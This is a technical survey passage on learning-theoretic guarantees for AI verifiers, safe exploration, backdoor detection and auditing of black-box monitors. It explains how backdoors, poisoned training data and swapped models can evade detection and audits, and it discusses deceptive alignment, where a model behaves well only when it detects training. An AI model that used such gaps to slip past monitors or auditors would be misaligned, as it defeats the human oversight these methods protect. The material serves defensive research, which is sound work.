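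In this class, the unanimous rule accepts a trace exactly when the trace's group appears in the training examples. It needs about 690 examples to accept half of the correct traces and about 2,300 to accept 90%. Yet the VC dimension of the class is 1, because no verifier rejects traces from two groups. This is essentially the class for which the first version of Vapnik and Chervonenkis's problem could not be solved. They got around this by allowing a small error, but a verifier that must never approve a faulty trace can't do that, so no bound that depends only on d, ε, η and δ can hold for every class.

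### Classes closed under intersection

The number of examples needed falls back to about log|H| if the class is closed under intersection, meaning that for any two verifiers in H, H also contains the one that accepts exactly what both accept. A finite class of this kind contains the unanimous rule, so the ordinary bounds apply to that rule. The required number of examples is (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/(ηε), or about 9,900 for 1,000 verifiers. If the VC dimension d is finite, on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/(ηε) examples are enough, whatever the length of the traces.

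The learner in the "medium build" example already followed this rule, because the smallest rectangle around the positive examples is the region that every consistent rectangle accepts.

Another example is the puzzle in which a farmer has to ferry a fox, a chicken and some corn across a river without leaving the fox alone with the chicken or the chicken alone with the corn. The farmer and the three things he ferries can each be on either bank, which gives 16 states and 120 pairs of states between which a move might be legal. Each verifier is a list of legal moves, so there are 2¹²⁰ verifiers. The moves that two lists have in common form another list, so the class is closed under intersection. The unanimous rule accepts a move only if it has appeared in a correct solution. About 86,000 solutions are enough for this rule, while the general formula gives about 10³⁹.

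Linear probes do not have this property, because the overlap of two half-planes is a wedge, not another half-plane. If a probe has only accepted examples to learn from, the unanimous rule accepts an input only if it lies in the smallest convex shape around those examples. With 4,096 activations and no more than 4,096 examples, that shape is flat and a new input almost never lies in it, so the rule would be sound but would reject nearly everything.

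Prompted monitors may be no better. There are about 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of up to 100 tokens, so the bound for the unanimous rule is useless unless those prompts have some special structure.

### Allowing a few bad approvals

In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) allow the reasoner to adapt freely. The verifier learns online, as in Littlestone's setting, and an expert reveals the first faulty step after each trace. With 1,000 candidate verifiers, a learner that follows the majority vote of those still consistent with the feedback (the version space) makes at most nine mistakes. A learner that may never approve a faulty step can be forced to make 999 mistakes, all of them rejections of correct steps.

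Between these extremes, the learner can have a budget of k bad approvals. For any finite class, it can then keep its total number of mistakes to at most the largest m for which

C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,k+1) ≤ |H|.

The left-hand side is the same sum as in the Sauer-Shelah lemma, with k + 1 in place of d.

| Bad approvals allowed | Most mistakes of both kinds, for 1,000 verifiers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999 |
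| 1 | 44 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 8 or more | 9 |

Allowing a learner one bad approval helps it far more than allowing any later one. In the class with 1,000 groups, a learner allowed one bad approval can accept everything until it approves a faulty trace. That trace identifies the faulty group, so the learner makes one mistake in total. Whether that mistake is acceptable depends on what the approved step does. A developer can discard a wrong line in a proof, but an agent may not be able to undo a command that deletes a database.

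A good verifier can also make a weak reasoner much stronger. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of proposing a correct next step whenever the steps so far are correct. It completes a 20-step solution about once in a million attempts. If a perfect verifier checks each proposal and the model gets up to ten tries per step, the chance that all ten fail is about 0.1% per step, so the model finishes about 98% of the time. Otherwise, the system returns "I don't know". With a learned verifier, the rate of wrong solutions depends on its soundness errors (approving wrong steps), while its completeness errors (rejecting correct steps) mostly lead to more abstentions.

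*Verify to Amplify* also shows why the verifier should train on the traces its own verdicts produce. In one construction, a wrong rejection causes the reasoner to propose a bad step it otherwise never uses. A perfect verifier makes no wrong rejections, so recordings of its work don't contain that step. A verifier that learns from n such recordings has a soundness error of order d/n, unless it rejects a constant share of correct steps. Training the verifier on its own interactions reduces the soundness error to order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, and shifts the remaining error to wrong rejections.

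### Safe reinforcement learning from yes/no labels

Unanimity can also control what an agent does while it learns. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and adjusts how it chooses them to earn more reward. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns this way might fall down the stairs before it learns to avoid them. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) gives a method, SABRE, for settings where people can label actions only as safe or unsafe. SABRE avoids every unsafe action, even during training.

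Yes/no labels carry less information than numbers. Suppose an action is safe when a linear function of a sensor reading is positive. The function's exact values at two different readings determine where it crosses zero. Labels of "safe" at a reading of 3 and "unsafe" at 7 show only that the crossing is somewhere between them. Numbers don't always help, though. In *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), filters for recorded robot behaviour learned as well from yes/no labels on 200 recordings as from numeric costs, apparently because a few simple features separated safe recordings from unsafe ones.

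SABRE's guarantees rest on several assumptions:

- The true safety rule belongs to a known class of finite VC dimension d, and the labels contain no errors.
- The agent knows one policy that is always safe, such as staying still or handing control to a person.
- A standard reinforcement learning algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward, while using only the policies it is allowed to use.
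- A limited number of safe policies, taken together, visit any set of states at least as often as any one safe policy does.
- As the surviving safety rules get closer to the true one, the set of states on which they disagree shrinks in proportion.

The agent follows only the known safe policy and policies that every surviving rule classifies as safe. A state is in the region of disagreement if the surviving rules disagree about some action there. SABRE temporarily replaces the reward with a bonus for reaching this region. If the agent pursued reward and asked for a label whenever it reached such a state, the region might shrink very slowly, because the most rewarding route may seldom pass through it. With the bonus, SABRE finds an undisputed policy that reaches the region often, runs it for a batch of episodes, and asks for the disputed labels at the states it saw. It repeats this several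 times before enlarging the set of permitted policies. If an episode has T actions, T enlargements are enough, since each one in effect settles the safety of one more action along the way.

SABRE never rules out the true rule, so it never takes an unsafe action and always returns a safe policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, that policy's reward is within ε of the best safe policy's. Bennett and colleagues' bound on the number of labels grows like A × T² × d × log(1/ε), where A is the number of actions, leaving out other logarithms and the constants from the last two assumptions. Their bound on the number of episodes grows at least as fast as T⁴ × d/ε. Reducing ε from 10% to 0.1% therefore triples the bound on labels but multiplies the bound on episodes by at least 100. The agent can practise alone for most of that time, and people only have to judge the cases where the rules disagree.

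Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE in a small simulated environment with four actions and episodes of five steps. SABRE first explored a low-reward route on which safety was easier to learn, and then found a nearly optimal policy. Over 7,000 episodes, it requested labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered and took no unsafe actions. An ordinary algorithm reached a similar reward but took many unsafe actions. The test is only a demonstration, because the candidate safety rules were linear by design and included the true rule.

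### What later work changed

The known safe policy is a strong assumption, because in some states no safe action is left, as when a car is travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a brick wall. *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto, 2024) drops this assumption and requires the agent to look ahead, so that safe actions remain available until the end of the episode. The method also tolerates label errors. It instead assumes that the probability of safety is an increasing function of a weighted sum of known features, and that these features change smoothly from state to state. The agent must also know a conservative policy that keeps each change of state small, such as driving slowly at constant speed. Safety then holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

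SABRE also relies on people who can label an action that the agent hasn't taken. Without such labels, an agent that must stay safe may never be able to leave its initial safe set, however long it runs. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) describes how this happens when, for every action outside the set, some rule in the class fits everything the agent could observe inside the set but classifies that action as unsafe. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) sorts research on safe exploration by the extra information used to avoid this problem, including full knowledge of the constraints, a safe fallback action or a mentor.

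In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. The agent has no safe policy to start from, nobody resets its environment, and it never observes how dangerous its actions were. They prove that, in general, an agent that doesn't keep asking at a constant rate is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. But the rate of questions and the agent's total added risk of catastrophe both approach zero over time under two conditions. An action the mentor takes in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar ones, and the mentor's policy must belong to a class of finite Littlestone dimension, or to one of finite VC dimension with smooth inputs. Ordinary online learning guarantees only that the average loss per round approaches zero, which would still allow many catastrophes.

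### If the true rule is not in the class

The proofs of perfect soundness and of SABRE's safety both rely on the true rule being in the version space. Without that, a unanimous verdict can be wrong. Suppose a motor runs safely at 20 to 40 revolutions per second and at 60 to 80, but shakes itself apart in between, and each rule in the safety class marks a single band of speeds as safe. After the labels "safe" at 30 and "safe" at 70, every band left in the version space contains 50, so the unanimous verdict on that dangerous speed is "safe".

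More examples of safe speeds make this worse, because they stretch the smallest consistent band until it covers the entire dangerous range. They also don't reveal the problem, since a band from 20 to 80 fits all of them. A label for 50 would have revealed it, because no band can include safe speeds on both sides of 50 and exclude 50 itself. But SABRE saves labels by requesting them only where the surviving rules disagree, so it never checks the unanimous approvals on which its safety depends, including the approval of 50.

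Labeling errors have a similar effect. If an expert marks one faulty trace as correct, the learner eliminates the true verifier, and the unanimous rule then accepts that trace. A set of 696,000 examples with one wrong label in 1,000 would contain about 700 such mistakes.

Bennett and colleagues say a major limitation of their work is that it assumes the class contains a correct verifier. Balcan and colleagues show that the usual agnostic bounds, which don't need this assumption, apply to the first two verification goals. With 1,000 verifiers to choose from, coming within one percentage point of the best one takes about 212,000 examples, compared with 991 when the class contains a correct verifier. If the best verifier fails on 5% of problems, the learned one may fail on 6%. Balcan and colleagues give no such result for the third goal.

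A larger class is more likely to contain the true rule, but its surviving rules can disagree in more ways. In the extreme case, H contains every possible verifier, and the unanimous rule accepts only the traces in its training data. Developers can also check a random sample of the verdicts on which all the surviving rules agree, as they would test a finished monitor. But like simple verification, this does not protect against a reasoner that searches for cases where the agreed verdict is wrong.

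## When can a defender tell that an input triggers a backdoor?

A checker can also fail because someone has tampered with it. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on certain inputs, called triggers, and almost exactly as before on everything else. For example, a contractor who trains a monitor could alter it to pass one dangerous command that it would otherwise flag. If that command is rare, a test on random inputs will probably miss the change.

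Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors showed in 2022 that, for some kinds of model and under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the weights can detect. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) therefore studies a more limited task, in which the defender only has to decide, when a particular input arrives, whether it is a trigger.

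### The game

Both sides know the class H of yes/no functions, and the attacker also knows the defender's method. The game has five moves:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from H.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function f* from H. It must differ from f on x*, and the inputs on which the two differ must have a total probability of at most ε.
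4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*.
5. The defender accepts the input as ordinary or rejects it as a trigger.

The defender sees the full description of the function, such as its weights, and can run it on as many random inputs from the distribution as they like. They never see the other function. If H contains no f* that meets both conditions, the defender wins automatically when the coin picks the altered function. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, where guessing wins half the time. A smaller ε helps the defender in this game because it restricts the attacker more.

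### Why the trigger must be random

If attackers could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that disagree on one input and present either as the original. The defender could not tell from the functions which one was altered.

Even a random trigger isn't enough to make detection possible if the attacker sees it before choosing f. Christiano and colleagues show this with a class in which each function flags exactly one input. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely commands. No function flags two of them, so d = 1. An attacker who already knows x* can choose an f that flags only x* and an f* that flags only some other random command. The two functions differ on two commands, so ε is 0.2%. Whether the coin selects f or f*, the defender receives a function that flags one random command, together with an unrelated random command. An unaltered function flags the given command by coincidence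 once in 1,000 games, but the attacker can imitate that too, so no method does better than guessing.

In the actual game, the attacker has to choose f before the trigger is drawn at random. Suppose f flags only command 17. The trigger is almost always some other command, and the only function in H that disagrees with f on that command is the one that flags it. The defender can therefore reject whenever the function it is given flags the command it is given. This fails only when the drawn command is 17, so the defender wins 99.9% of the time.

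### How much confidence is possible

With no limit on computing time, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ hides constant factors. Their proof gives a method with confidence of at least 1 − 15dε, and an attack that holds every method to at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2 or 1/2, whichever is larger. The confidence approaches 100% exactly when ε becomes small compared with 1/d.

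The attack uses a shattered set of d inputs. The attacker gives d − 1 of them a probability of ε each, gives the last one the remaining probability, and chooses f's labels on the d − 1 rare inputs at random by coin toss. If the trigger is a rare input, the attacker flips its label and leaves the others alone, which is always possible on a shattered set. The flipped label is as random as the original, so the defender can only guess. If the trigger is the last input and its probability exceeds ε, the attacker isn't allowed to change its label, so the defender can safely accept. For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1%, the trigger is a rare input 99.9% of the time, so the defender wins barely more than half of the games.

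When ε is much smaller than 1/d, the defender can work out which label the original function would give the input. They run the function they received on a random sample, use the resulting labels to predict the input's label, and compare the prediction with the label the received function gives the input. They repeat this with fresh samples and reject the input if most of the comparisons show a mismatch.

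A small sample gives poor predictions, but a large one is likely to include inputs on which f and f* differ. With about 1/(5ε) inputs, the chance of including any such input is at most 20%, so in at least 80% of samples every label is the one f would have given. The trigger was drawn before the attacker chose f*, so for a learner trained on f's labels it is just another random input.

For d = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶, each vote uses about 200,000 examples. The prediction method described below is then wrong on a random input with probability at most 0.5%. If the function is unaltered, the chance that more than half of the votes are wrong is at most 1%, because otherwise the average error would exceed 0.5%. If the function has been altered, the defender loses only if at least half of the votes are wrong, which requires that either bad samples or failed predictions affect at least a quarter of the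 votes. With 2,000 votes, the chance that a quarter of the samples are bad is below one in 20,000. The chance that a quarter of the predictions fail on good labels is at most 2%. Averaging the unaltered and altered cases gives a loss rate of about 1.5%, or a confidence of about 98.5%. The attack shows that no method can guarantee more than 99.95%.

These 2,000 votes take 400 million labelled inputs, but the labels come from running the model, so nobody has to review them. More votes would not strengthen the guarantee much. Voting protects against an unlucky sample, but if the trigger is hard to predict from any sample, most of the votes will be wrong.

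### Predicting one missing label

The calculation needs a method that sees m − 1 labelled examples and predicts the next label with an average error of at most d/m. A method that picks an arbitrary function that fits the examples can have an error larger than this by a logarithmic factor. David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth found a method that achieves the d/m bound, called the one-inclusion strategy.

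The strategy first lists every labelling that H produces on all m inputs, including the new one, and draws a line between any two labellings that differ on exactly one input. It puts an arrow on each line before looking at the known labels. The m − 1 known labels rule out all but at most two labellings. If one remains, the strategy predicts the label it gives the new input. If two remain, they differ only on the new input, so a line joins them, and the strategy uses the labelling that the arrow points to.

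For cut-off monitors on the scores 3, 5 and 7, the four possible labellings form a chain from "flag none" to "flag all". Suppose each arrow between neighbouring labellings points to the one with fewer flags, and the correct labelling flags 5 and 7. The strategy wrongly passes 5 if its label is missing, but predicts correctly if the label of 3 or 7 is missing. Each input is equally likely to be the one without a label, so the probability of error is 1/3.

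In general, the number of inputs that would cause a mistake equals the number of arrows leading away from the right labelling. Haussler and his co-authors proved that the arrows can always be arranged so that at most d lead away from any labelling, which gives the error of d/m. This is possible because no collection of these labellings has more than d lines per labelling. That limit follows from the flag-removing steps in the second proof of the Sauer-Shelah lemma, which never reduce the number of lines. In the final collection, each labelling has at most d flags, and each line corresponds to removing one flag from a labelling.

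The predictions need not match any single member of H, according to *Adversarial Online Classification with a Preview* (2026). The d/m bound holds only on average over samples, which is all the backdoor proof needs. Warmuth conjectured that the strategy would also achieve the best possible rate with high probability, but *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (2022) disproves this.

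Christiano and colleagues give a second defence that doesn't relearn the function. It draws a random function from H, favouring those that rarely disagree with the one received, and rejects the input if the two disagree on it. If f and f* differ on at most ε of inputs, the alteration barely changes the odds of drawing any given function. The defence needs only one draw, but its loss rate is of order dε × log(1/(dε)), slightly worse than with voting. Christiano and colleagues think it may be easier to approximate for real networks, for instance by making small random changes to the weights.

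### Classes the size of a language model

For the fully fine-tuned model with 8 billion weights, the upper bound on d was 128 billion. If d is 10¹¹, a guarantee of 98.5% requires ε to be at most 10⁻¹⁴, and each vote would use 20 trillion inputs. The guarantee is better than chance only if ε is below about 3 × 10⁻¹³. Once ε reaches about 10⁻¹¹, or one input in 100 billion, the attack prevents every method from doing better than chance on the least favourable distribution.

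Defenders may do better in practice, since large networks often learn from far fewer examples than the bounds require. The Alignment Research Center's post *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* notes that a defence based on learning would benefit from this too.

The post also argues that ε is plausibly small compared with 1/d for an ordinarily trained model. If there are about as many training examples as parameters, a larger ε would make the bad behaviour appear often during training, and training would then remove it.

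This argument supports the right order of magnitude for ε, but the theorem requires a much smaller value. If training uses 20 independent examples per unit of d and none reveals a difference, we can be 95% confident that ε is below 0.15/d. At that value, the proved guarantee is no better than guessing, and the attack rules out any guarantee above about 92.5%. Supporting a guarantee of 98.5% this way would require about 3,000 examples per unit of d.

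### What an efficient defender can do

The one-inclusion strategy takes exponential time because it searches through possible arrangements of arrows. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a defender can reach any confidence 1 − δ in time polynomial in the input length and 1/δ, as long as ε is below some inverse polynomial in the same quantities.

Every class that an efficient algorithm can PAC learn is also efficiently defendable, since the defender can use that algorithm for the votes. The converse is false, at least if programs can consult a shared table of random bits. One counterexample is a class of 2ⁿ functions on n-bit inputs, each with its own random labels in the table. Any two disagree on about half of the inputs, so the attacker has no permitted f* and the defender can accept everything. But no efficient learner can find the right function. Christiano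 and colleagues also extend the class so that each function may treat one openly listed input as an exception. The attacker can then always insert a backdoor, but the defender only needs to check whether the given input is the exception. They conjecture that a similar example exists without the random table.

Efficient defence can be impossible for richer classes, such as Boolean circuits of polynomial size. These circuits compute their outputs with simple logical operations and are about as expressive as neural networks. The impossibility proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, and of efficient indistinguishability obfuscation. Such obfuscation rewrites circuits so that no efficient test can tell which of two circuits with the same behaviour was the starting point. Under these assumptions, the attacker can choose f and f* that differ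 only on the trigger, and no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than guessing.

A defender with unlimited computation time would win almost all of these games. For circuits that are described by 10¹¹ bits and read 100-bit inputs, d is at most 10¹¹ and ε can be 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the loss rate is at most about 10⁻¹⁸. The trigger is therefore statistically easy to recognize, and the only obstacle is computation time.

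Defence sometimes takes much less computation than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. If all n-bit inputs are equally likely, the defender can evaluate the tree once on the given input and reject the input if the path checks too many different bits. For trees with at most 1,000 leaves, 99% confidence and ε below 10⁻¹⁰, the defender rejects the input if the path checks more than 16 different bits.

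This works because a path that tests k bits handles a 2⁻ᵏ share of inputs. If f and f* differ on the trigger, they also differ on every input that follows the same two paths. These inputs can make up at most ε of the total, so at least one of the paths must be long. Because f has few leaves, few inputs follow long paths in it, and a random trigger is unlikely to be one of them. The long path is therefore almost certainly in f*.

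Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function reaches its output without running it on other inputs. A similar check on logical formulas might look for a gate that receives an unusual combination of signals. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. The formula differs from a simple two-variable formula on only one input, but on random inputs each of its gates receives each possible combination of signals at least one-eighth of the time. Rewriting the formula first would expose the rare case. Whether circuits of logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable remains open.

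### Backdoors planted through training data

The voting defence comes from work on poisoned training data. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who can replace a fraction η of the n training examples to cause a mistake on one chosen input. The learner splits the data into about 7ηn parts, trains a classifier on each and takes a vote. Each replaced example can spoil only one part, so the attacker controls at most about a seventh of the votes. The error is of order dη, where d is the VC dimension, and this is the best possible. The backdoor defender can draw new samples instead of splitting an existing one.

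Both results assume that the class contains a perfect function. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that without this assumption, poisoning adds an error of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. For d = 1,000 and η = 10⁻⁶, that is about 3% instead of 0.1%, ignoring constants. The learner must also make random choices, because an attacker can force any deterministic learner to make roughly twice the best function's error.

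An attacker who poisons training data has less power than one who chooses f* directly. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training on m such examples installs a rule that determines which inputs are triggers, then training is a way to learn that rule, and a defender with m labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same training to recover it about as accurately. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, no efficient attacker can install it this way. The impossibility result for circuits therefore doesn't apply to these attacks.

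Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. When the trigger was a value of at least 512 in one secret position, the attacker's models classified 86–94% of new inputs correctly after 10,000 poisoned triggers, and the defender's models classified 85–93% correctly. When the rule used secret weights on all 16 positions, both classified only about 50% correctly, although the attacker's models had fitted 82–87% of their training examples.

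This defence needs labelled examples of triggers, whereas the defender in the original game has only one suspicious input. Kaneko also tried to get examples by searching a backdoored model for likely triggers. This worked well when the trigger combined up to eight fixed strings, though it needed more examples. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 5% error within 10,000 examples.

### Triggers that are not random

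Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well when it detects signs of training and badly when those signs are missing. In this analogy, f is a model that always behaves well, f* is the deceptive one, and x* is an input that triggers the bad behaviour. Hilton (2024) explains in the talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* that the concern is that current training methods improve average behaviour but don't give good guarantees about the worst case.

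The analogy between backdoors and deceptive alignment fails because defence depends on the trigger being chosen at random, and a deceptive model's trigger depends on what the model has learned about its situation. ARC warns that the voting defence may exploit this flaw in the analogy, since it works by drawing samples that probably miss the trigger. Training new models from scratch could also reproduce the deception, and then they would all vote with the deceptive model.

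Christiano and colleagues have more hope for mechanistic defences, which might detect the computation that identifies when a model is no longer in training. They also suggest giving the defender a record of the model's training. Developers can observe the whole training process of their own models, and in the construction for circuits, a defender who knew the attacker's secret key could easily recognize the trigger.

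A different approach lets the attacker choose the input but makes assumptions about the correct labels. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) remove the effect of backdoors without looking for them. Their example is a program that adds numbers modulo n but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the defender picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it to add the results. Each of the three steps fails with probability of about 15%, so the answer is right at least 55% of the time, and a majority vote over many values of u is almost always right. Knowing that the program fails on a particular x and y doesn't help an attacker, because the program receives that pair only by chance.

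The same idea works for models if the correct outputs are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple Boolean functions, such as small, shallow decision trees. The defender doesn't need access to the weights, but does need to know which of these simple structures the correct outputs have. The correct verdicts of a safety monitor may have no such structure.

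## Can an auditor certify a model from its answers to queries?

The defender in the backdoor game can inspect the model's weights, but an outside auditor often can't. A regulator who wants to know whether a company's monitor treats two groups of users alike may only be able to send it inputs and record the verdicts. The company can also replace the monitor after the audit. The new one may treat the groups very differently, even if it gives the same verdict on every input the regulator sent.

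### The audit game

Yan and Zhang (2022) formalized this problem in *Active Fairness Auditing*. The auditor knows the class H and which group each input belongs to, but not which member of H the owner uses. The auditor sends queries one at a time and can choose each one based on the earlier answers. Afterwards, the owner may switch to any member of the version space, which is the set of classifiers in H that give the same answers to those queries. If the owner changed one of those answers, the auditor could find out by repeating the query.

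The auditor checks demographic parity, which compares how often a model gives a positive answer in each group. For a monitor, the gap is the percentage of group A's messages it flags minus the percentage of group B's. It ranges from −100 to 100 percentage points.

The leftover uncertainty is the largest difference between the gaps of any two monitors in the version space. If it is at most 10 points, the auditor can report the midpoint of the possible gaps and be off by at most 5 points, even if the owner switches to another monitor consistent with the answers. Yan and Zhang call such an audit manipulation-proof.

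If the owner keeps the same monitor, the audit is much easier. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,476 random queries in each group are enough to estimate the gap to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. As in the test of a finished monitor, the number of queries needed doesn't depend on the VC dimension.

In an example from Yan and Zhang, estimating the gap takes far fewer queries than a manipulation-proof audit. Group B has a single input, which every monitor passes, and H can produce every labelling of group A's inputs. If group A has a million inputs, 30 random queries estimate the gap to within 25 points with 95% confidence. A manipulation-proof audit of the same precision takes half a million queries, because the owner can change the verdict on every input the auditor did not query.

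### What the auditor gains by knowing the class

For a small class, well-chosen queries can determine all of a model's answers. Suppose there are 1,000 messages with different suspicion scores, and H is the class of cut-off monitors. The auditor can query the message with the middle score, then the middle of the undecided half, and so on. After ten queries, the auditor knows the monitor's verdict on every message. Ten random queries would leave about 180 messages undecided on average if the cut-off is near the middle.

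Yan and Zhang describe the best deterministic strategy for any finite class. They assign each version space a number, which is 0 if the remaining uncertainty is small enough. Otherwise, it is one more than the number for the version space left after the best next query and the least helpful answer. No deterministic strategy can guarantee the required precision with fewer queries than the number for H, and the best strategy never needs more. But even approximating this number is computationally intractable under standard assumptions.

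They therefore propose a more practical method based on online learning. The auditor guesses a monitor that fits the answers so far, then looks for a small set of queries that would reduce the remaining uncertainty enough if the guess were right about all of them. If the owner's answers match the guess, the audit ends. Otherwise, the guess was wrong and the auditor makes another. If each guess follows the majority of the version space, at most log₂|H| guesses are wrong, as in online learning. The total number of queries is at most the cost of H multiplied by log₂|H| and some further logarithmic factors. Finding the queries requires training many models from the class, which takes a lot of computation if each one is a large network.

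### When the class can produce every labelling

For very flexible classes, this effort gains nothing. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, consider a class that can produce every labelling of a finite input space. They prove that the leftover uncertainty, in points, is then

200 − (percentage of group A queried + percentage of group B queried).

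For example, take 12 messages, four from group A and eight from group B. The auditor queries the monitor on two messages from group A and four from group B. The monitor flags half of the queried messages in each group, so the gap between the two groups' flag rates is zero in the sample.

1. The owner must keep the six recorded verdicts but can choose the other six freely, because H contains every labelling.
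2. To make the gap as large as possible, the owner flags the other two messages in group A and passes the other four in group B. The monitor then flags three of four in group A and two of eight in group B, so the gap is 75 − 25 = 50 points.
3. To make the gap as small as possible, the owner does the reverse. The monitor then flags one of four in group A and six of eight in group B, which gives 25 − 75 = −50 points.
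4. The leftover uncertainty is 100 points, which matches the formula, 200 − (50 + 50).

Other answers would have shifted both extremes by the same amount, and a different choice of two messages from group A and four from group B would have left just as many messages free. Only the number of queries in each group matters, so picking that many at random works as well as any other strategy.

The auditor still has to decide how to split the queries between the groups. With six queries, asking about all of group A and two messages from group B would lower the leftover uncertainty to 75 points, but the estimate for group B would be based on only two answers. The theorem compares other strategies with random sampling within each group, where the auditor can split the queries between the groups in any proportion.

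With a million messages in each group, 10,000 queries per group leave the gap between the groups uncertain by 198 percentage points. Reducing this to 10 points takes 1.9 million queries in total, while 2,952 are enough to estimate the gap to within five points if the owner doesn't switch models. If the auditor doesn't know H, or knows that H contains every labelling, the answers rule out nothing about the inputs that weren't queried.

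The same counting argument applies to other rates. Suppose the auditor tests a monitor on 3,000 of a million harmful inputs and it catches all of them. If H can produce every labelling, the owner can switch to a monitor that catches those 3,000 and misses the other 997,000. Godinot and colleagues extend their results to any difference between the rates of "yes" answers under two conditions, but note that manipulation-proof auditing remains an open problem for properties such as privacy.

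### Classes that fit almost every labelling

Godinot and colleagues think it unlikely that a practical class can produce every labelling of the whole input space. They therefore consider classes that can fit any labels on a limited number of inputs and still match a particular rule on the rest with error rate ε. Researchers call this benign overfitting, and some large networks show it.

The two rules that matter for the audit are "flag exactly group A" and "flag exactly group B". The paper's bound for this case is zero or negative whenever the auditor queries the same share of each group, but counting the errors directly gives a more useful bound. In the example with a million messages per group, 1.98 million remain unqueried after the audit. If ε is 5%, each of the two extreme monitors departs from its rule on 99,000 of them, and each departure moves the gap by at most one ten-thousandth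 of a point. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at least 198 − 2 × 9.9 = 178.2 points. Random sampling leaves at most 198 points, so no strategy with the same number of queries in each group can beat it by more than 19.8 points.

This argument assumes the model can infer a person's group from the input. The extreme monitors are also of little use to their owner, because outside the audited inputs they judge messages almost entirely by who sent them. An owner who wants a working product would probably use only part of the available range.

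### A model with limited memory

Godinot and colleagues analyse a dictionary model, a case between cut-offs and unlimited flexibility. It stores labels for m inputs chosen by the owner and answers "no" to everything else. These dictionaries are exactly the monitors that flag at most m inputs, and the class has VC dimension m.

Each queried input that the dictionary flags uses up one of its m entries. If m′ entries remain after the audit, the owner can use them to flag up to m′ unqueried inputs, all in group A to raise the gap or all in group B to lower it. The leftover uncertainty, as a fraction, is therefore

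min(unqueried inputs in A, m′)/(size of A) + min(unqueried inputs in B, m′)/(size of B).

The table applies this formula to 1,000 inputs, with 300 in group A and 700 in group B. The auditor queries the same share of each group, and the dictionary passes every queried input, so m′ = m.

| Memory (m) | Leftover uncertainty after 100 queries | After 300 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24 points | 24 points |
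| 100 | 48 points | 48 points |
| 300 | 133 points | 113 points |
| 500 | 161 points | 140 points |
| 700 | 180 points | 140 points |
| 1,000 | 180 points | 140 points |

If the memory is large, the dictionary can flag every unqueried input in either group, so the remaining uncertainty is the same as for a class that contains every labelling. If the memory is small, m limits the uncertainty, and 200 more queries that find no flagged inputs don't reduce it.

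Choosing the right queries can help a great deal when m is small. If m = 50 and the dictionary flags 50 inputs, an auditor who queries all 50 uses up the dictionary's memory and leaves no uncertainty. One hundred random queries would find about five of them and leave about 21 points of uncertainty. But no strategy can be sure of finding the flagged inputs, because a "no" gives little information about where they are.

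### Capacity and manipulability in trained models

Godinot and colleagues tested the link between capacity and manipulation on three tabular datasets: StudentPerf (whether each of 395 students passes an exam), COMPAS (whether each of 6,172 people reoffends) and AdultIncome (whether each of 22,268 people earns at least $50,000). They used linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees. Across the four types of model, they tried 500 settings of parameters such as maximum tree depth, and treated each setting as a separate class.

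They measured a class's capacity by its Rademacher complexity, averaged over samples of different sizes. To measure its manipulability, they drew 15 random audit sets, each containing 10% of the data. For each set, they trained one model to maximize the gap and another to minimize it, with both required to match the audited answers. The difference between the two models' gaps estimates the uncertainty that remains after the audit.

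Manipulability rose with capacity on all three datasets. On StudentPerf and AdultIncome, some tree-based classes reached the maximum capacity of 1, and their leftover uncertainty was also close to its maximum. On COMPAS, no class had a capacity above 0.2, and the effect was weaker. Linear models and perceptrons left little uncertainty on the two larger datasets, whatever their settings. The paper shows these relationships in scatter plots, without a correlation coefficient.

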